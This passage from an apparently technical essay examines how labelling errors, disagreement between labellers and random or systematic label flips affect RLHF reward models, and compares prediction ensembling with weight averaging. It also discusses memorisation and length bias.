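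Some indirect evidence points the same way. GPT-4 agreed with the human labels little more than half the time on the pairs that Wang and colleagues' reward models scored about equally. *Aligning to Illusions* also reports an experiment in which language models compared two responses and were then given false information about which one they had chosen. They were more likely to accept it when their original preference was weak. However, the paper counted a preference as weak if it contradicted the human label, which doesn't show that the model found the two responses close in quality.

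Errors concentrated on close pairs aren't necessarily shared. If labellers decide close calls at random, a run can fit the resulting errors only by memorising details of individual pairs, as with uniform flips. But if they choose the longer response, the errors follow a rule that every run can learn.

### Mistakes and differences of opinion

Some labels that look wrong reflect a real difference of opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of "helpful", which one labeller may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Their labels will conflict even though each can apply their own meaning consistently and neither has made a mistake.

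If weight averaging suppresses whatever only a few runs learn, it may suppress a minority's consistent opinion along with memorised mistakes. An experimenter who counted every label that disagreed with the majority as an error would record the loss of that opinion as an improvement.

Asking the same person twice can help separate mistakes from opinions, since a careless slip is less likely to recur than a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repetitions in two datasets of ratings out of 100, PRISM (ratings of chatbot responses) and PluriHarms (ratings of how harmful requests were). When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests, almost identical in meaning, for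 help in sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

The researchers then examined 44 inconsistent cases in PRISM where the prompt and response were identical. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, 14 a judgement made up on the spot, four a misreading of the task, and one a genuine but unsettled view. These cases show that much of the inconsistency within one person's ratings is noise, but they don't show how much of the disagreement between people is noise. They also involve ratings rather than comparisons, and a 15-point change in a rating need not reverse a preference between two responses.

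Some of this noise may be biased in one direction. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. If inconsistent raters really are more lenient, every model trained on their ratings will learn some of that leniency. But the difference could partly be an artifact of the rating scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

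People may also fail to notice a wrong label when they see one. In *Aligning to Illusions*, participants chose between two responses and then justified their choice, but on some trials the page showed the response they had rejected instead. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps, though the swaps were harder to notice because the page didn't show the two responses side by side. The experiment didn't measure how often labellers choose wrongly, but it suggests that asking them to explain a label is a poor way to check it.

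### Rising flip rates in a single reward model

The same paper measured how random flips affect individual reward models of two kinds, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion), trained for one pass through Anthropic's dialogue data. The test used 8,552 separate pairs with their original labels. The reward margin, the average gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores, halved at a flip rate of 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy fell much more slowly. The table gives more detailed results, apparently for DeBERTa.

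| Labels flipped | Accuracy lost (points) | Test pairs ranked differently from the model without flips | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | – | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 11.3% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | – | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 17.4 | 43.7% | 0.15 |

A smaller margin isn't necessarily a sign of damage, because flips also shrink the gaps of a model that has learned only the general pattern, without changing its rankings. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, such a model's gap on a pair shrinks from $\Delta$ to $\Delta'$, where

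$$\sigma(\Delta') = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\bigl(1-\sigma(\Delta)\bigr).$$

Small gaps shrink to about $1-2\varepsilon$ of their original size, so they halve at a flip rate of 25%. Larger gaps halve at lower rates, about 20% for a gap of 2 and about 10% for a gap of 4. DeBERTa's halving point could therefore partly reflect how far apart its scores were to begin with, but the formula can't explain why Gemma's margin halved only at a flip rate above 25%.

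If the gaps between scores all shrank by the same factor, best-of-N sampling would still pick the same response. In reinforcement learning, halving all the scores has the same effect as doubling the KL penalty, so a developer can undo it by halving the penalty.

Changed rankings are better evidence of damage than the drop in accuracy. With 10% of labels flipped, the model ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained without flips, but its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. About 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right, so most of the changes cancelled out in the accuracy score. Two runs trained on unflipped labels would probably also disagree on some pairs, so the flips may not have caused all of these changes.

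In a best-of-N test with up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, choosing with the model trained on unflipped labels raised the control reward by 0.335. With half the labels flipped, the gain was about zero, although the scores from the model trained on those labels kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The control reward came from a model trained on the same unflipped labels, so the 0.335 probably overstates the improvement.

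### What accuracy leaves out

These results make small differences in accuracy between prediction ensembling and weight averaging harder to interpret. DeBERTa lost two points of accuracy when the flip rate rose from 20% to 30%, so at that level one point corresponds to about five percentage points of flips. Ramé and colleagues found roughly the same rate: flipping 25% of labels lowered accuracy on their out-of-distribution test by about five points. With those flipped labels, their merged model beat the ensemble on that test by less than one point, which is at most about the accuracy gained by correcting a fifth of the flipped labels.

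Two combiners with equal accuracy could still rank many pairs differently. A comparison would be more informative if it also reported how often each combiner's ranking differs from that of a model trained on unflipped labels. The disagreement between two separately trained models of this kind would serve as a baseline. Raw margins would be less useful because the two methods can produce scores on different scales.

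The correlation between the model's scores and length would also be worth reporting. In *Aligning to Illusions*, it rose from 0.16 to 0.29 as the flip rate went from zero to 30%, although the flips were unrelated to length. At 50%, where the labels carried no information, the ordinary correlation fell back to 0.15, but the rank correlation was 0.39. The scores at that rate were close together, but their order still depended partly on length.

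The paper takes this as a sign that reward models rely more on surface features when labels are less informative. If that happens in every run, random flips can produce a shared error that neither prediction ensembling nor weight averaging would remove. The paper gives only one figure for each flip rate, so it is unclear how much the effect varied between runs.

### Flips that follow a rule

Another experiment in the same paper flipped 30% of the labels, chosen by reward margin. Flipping the highest-margin pairs left the reward signal largely intact, but flipping the lowest-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. After the low-margin flips, DeBERTa ranked 40% of test pairs differently than it did when trained without flips, compared with 23% after the high-margin flips.

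Errors on close pairs may therefore do more harm than uniform flips at the same rate. But the experiment is more extreme than ordinary human error. Unsure labellers still choose the better response about half the time, so their labels are uninformative, whereas reversing every close pair teaches the model a consistently wrong rule.

The result also seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that reversing the labels with the lowest gaps improved reward models. Those gaps were strongly negative, whereas *Aligning to Illusions* doesn't specify whether its lowest margins were negative or merely close to zero, which would select very different pairs.

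*Beyond Binary Preferences* compares random noise with noise it calls systematic. The labels had seven levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. Systematic noise moved a label one level up or down with equal probability, while random noise replaced it with any of the seven levels. The table gives average scores on RewardBench, where the model trained on unchanged labels scored 84.3%. The last column is calculated from the noise rule.

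| Labels affected | Moved one level | Replaced at random | Preferences reversed by random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 21% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% | 32% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% | 43% |

Moving every label by one level did no measurable harm. This noise can strengthen or weaken a preference, turn a slight preference into a tie, or turn a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference and has no overall direction. The experiment therefore suggests that reward models tolerate errors in the strength of a preference, but it doesn't test errors that consistently favour the wrong response.

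Luo and colleagues tested such errors in simulations where the true preference was a known direction in a space of features. They used direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In this simple setting, it is the same logistic regression as Bradley-Terry training. With correct labels, the learned direction was about 9 degrees from the true one. Across flip rates from 10% to 40%, this angle averaged 22 degrees when labels were flipped at random and 34 degrees when the flips were tied to an irrelevant feature.

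Correcting for the overall flip rate made the size of the learned preferences more accurate but barely changed either angle. The most accurate method tested still left an error of about 32 degrees from the feature-related flips. The simulations did not include ensembles or weight averages, but averaging can't correct a direction that every run learns wrongly. Stern and colleagues similarly found that averaging image classifiers helped much less when the wrong labels followed a pattern.

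### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied memorisation in real preference data without adding any flips. For each pair, they compared models trained on it with models that had never seen it:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{in training}\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[P(y^+ \succ y^-) \mid \text{held out}\bigr].$$

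Counterfactual memorisation (CM) is how much training on a pair raises the average probability that models give to its labelled order. If that average is 0.95 for models trained on the pair and 0.40 for models that weren't, the CM is 0.55. Unlike excess agreement with flipped labels, CM doesn't require the experimenter to know which labels are wrong, and it accounts for each pair's difficulty. However, it requires training many models. Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 small reward models per dataset, each on a different subset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and held out of five.

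They used PRISM and a second dataset of conversations, and looked for features of the pairs that predicted memorisation. The strongest predictors differed between the datasets, but three patterns stood out:

- The models gained more from training on pairs where users had a strong preference than on pairs where the preference was slight.
- They picked up features of how the researchers had built each dataset, such as which language model wrote a response or which recruitment wave a user came from.
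- They tended to favour longer and more complex responses on unseen pairs, and had to memorise pairs where people preferred the shorter one. In PRISM, some of the most heavily memorised pairs had a preferred response of a single word.

The finding about strong preferences is surprising, because a model shouldn't need to memorise easy pairs. Part of the explanation may be that CM measures probability, so a rise from 0.80 to 0.98 counts as memorisation even though the model would have ranked the pair correctly anyway. For PRISM, the training objective also used the strength of each user's preference, which could have produced some of the effect directly. However, the other dataset showed the same pattern without such a term in the objective.

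The individual estimates are noisy because each pair had only five held-out models. The features explained 39% of the variation in CM in PRISM and 33% in the other dataset, but these associations don't prove what caused the memorisation. Verhoeven and colleagues reached the same conclusions in a smaller experiment with a larger model.

In these results, averages over many models show that memorisation partly follows features available to every run, such as style and length, and not only features particular to one run. The averages don't show whether separate runs store a given pair in the same weights, which would determine how much weight averaging reduces memorisation.

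### A preference for length under both combiners

If every run has learned to prefer longer responses, $p$ is close to 1 and both prediction ensembling and weight averaging preserve the preference, as Ramé and colleagues concede. Weight averaging can also remove the exceptions that a run has memorised, which makes the preference harder to correct.

Suppose a labeller rightly preferred the shorter response in a training pair. Ten runs share a length feature that favours the longer response with strength 1. Each has also memorised this exception through its own feature, which favours the shorter response with strength 1.5. The algebraic model gives the following contributions, with positive numbers favouring the shorter response.

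| Scored by | Length | Memorised exceptions | Total | Response ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Shorter (correct) |
| Ensemble of ten | −1 | 10 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 1.5 | 0.5 | Shorter (correct) |
| Weight average of ten | −1 | 10 × 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.15 | −0.85 | Longer (wrong) |

The calculation would be the same if the labeller had been wrong to prefer the shorter response, but weight averaging would then have corrected a mistake. Weight averaging filters features by how many runs share them, regardless of whether the label is right. Losing one memorised training pair matters little in itself, but if the memorised exception also helped a run identify other prompts that call for a short answer, the merged model would lose that ability too. On a new pair where none of the exceptions apply, a single run, the ensemble and the weight average all score the longer response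 higher.

An experimenter could test this by taking labels from a gold reward model and flipping them only on pairs where the shorter response had won. A second set of runs would train on the same number of random flips. If the theory is right, weight averaging should reduce agreement with the random flips more than with the length-related ones. The test should also include correctly labelled pairs where the shorter response won, to check whether weight averaging reduces agreement with these correct exceptions too.
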